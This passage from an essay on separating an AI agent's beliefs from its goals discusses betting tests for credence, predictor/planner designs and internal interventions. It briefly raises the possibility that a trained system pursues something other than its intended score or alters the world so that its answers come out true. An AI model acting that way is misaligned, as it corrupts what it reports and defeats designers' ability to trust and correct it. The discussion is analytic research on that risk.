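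Labelled records only help if they govern what the agent does. In a language agent, the model processes all the entries as text, and its output determines how they are used. Its training also gives it tendencies that are not in the records, such as fixing whatever a user mentions. The model could also treat "You desire to know whether the door is red" as an instruction to bring about a state of knowledge, in which case the label would be correct but the direction of fit would be wrong. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument and Zuppiroli and colleagues' scheme both concern structures that designers build around a model, so they leave open whether the model's weights keep beliefs and preferences separate.

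A tester could look for the separation between an agent's beliefs and goals in its behaviour, using gambles like those that determine probabilities in other decision theories. Suppose the tester offers the agent a choice between two bets with the same prize. One pays out if a door is red, and the other if a random number between 0 and 1 falls below some threshold. If the agent switches from the door bet to the number bet when the threshold rises past 0.7, its credence that the door is red is about 0.7. This works only if the agent can't tamper with the door and values the prize equally whatever the door's colour.

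The tester can then change one thing at a time. A clearer photograph of the door should move the switching point. Telling the agent that its owner would love a red door should change what it does when it has a brush, but not the switching point. If the switching point also rises, the agent's credence depends on its goals and isn't purely belief-like. If the switching point doesn't move, the agent has kept its credence separate from its goals in these cases, although the test doesn't show where either is stored or whether they would stay separate in a very different situation.

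### Where a designer needs the separation

How far a designer must separate a machine's beliefs from its goals depends on the remedy. For a dated question, or a score measured against a baseline, it may be enough to separate them in the specification, because the remedy works on any planner that actually maximises the score, whether or not anyone can find a belief inside it. A trained system is less certain to respond this way, since it may have learned to pursue something other than the score.

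Konek and Levinstein's rule for judging credences calls for a predictor that sets the credences and a separate planner that chooses the actions, much as in the Scientist AI design. The boundary between them is easier to check if the predictor sends its output to every component in the same form, as Zollman's broadcaster does, than if it sends each one a signal that triggers a particular act.

Predicting how a trained network will behave outside the tested cases requires its beliefs and goals to be separate in the network itself. The most direct evidence of this would come from changing the network's internal state. If the two are separate, altering whatever encodes the door's colour should change the network's answer but not its preferences, and altering a preference should not change the answer. Training may not produce parts that an engineer can alter separately. A network might learn a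 single tendency to make its answers and the world agree, like a handshake robot with its parameter set halfway. The engineer would then have no separate goal to correct, and would have to keep the brush out of the network's reach until it had answered.
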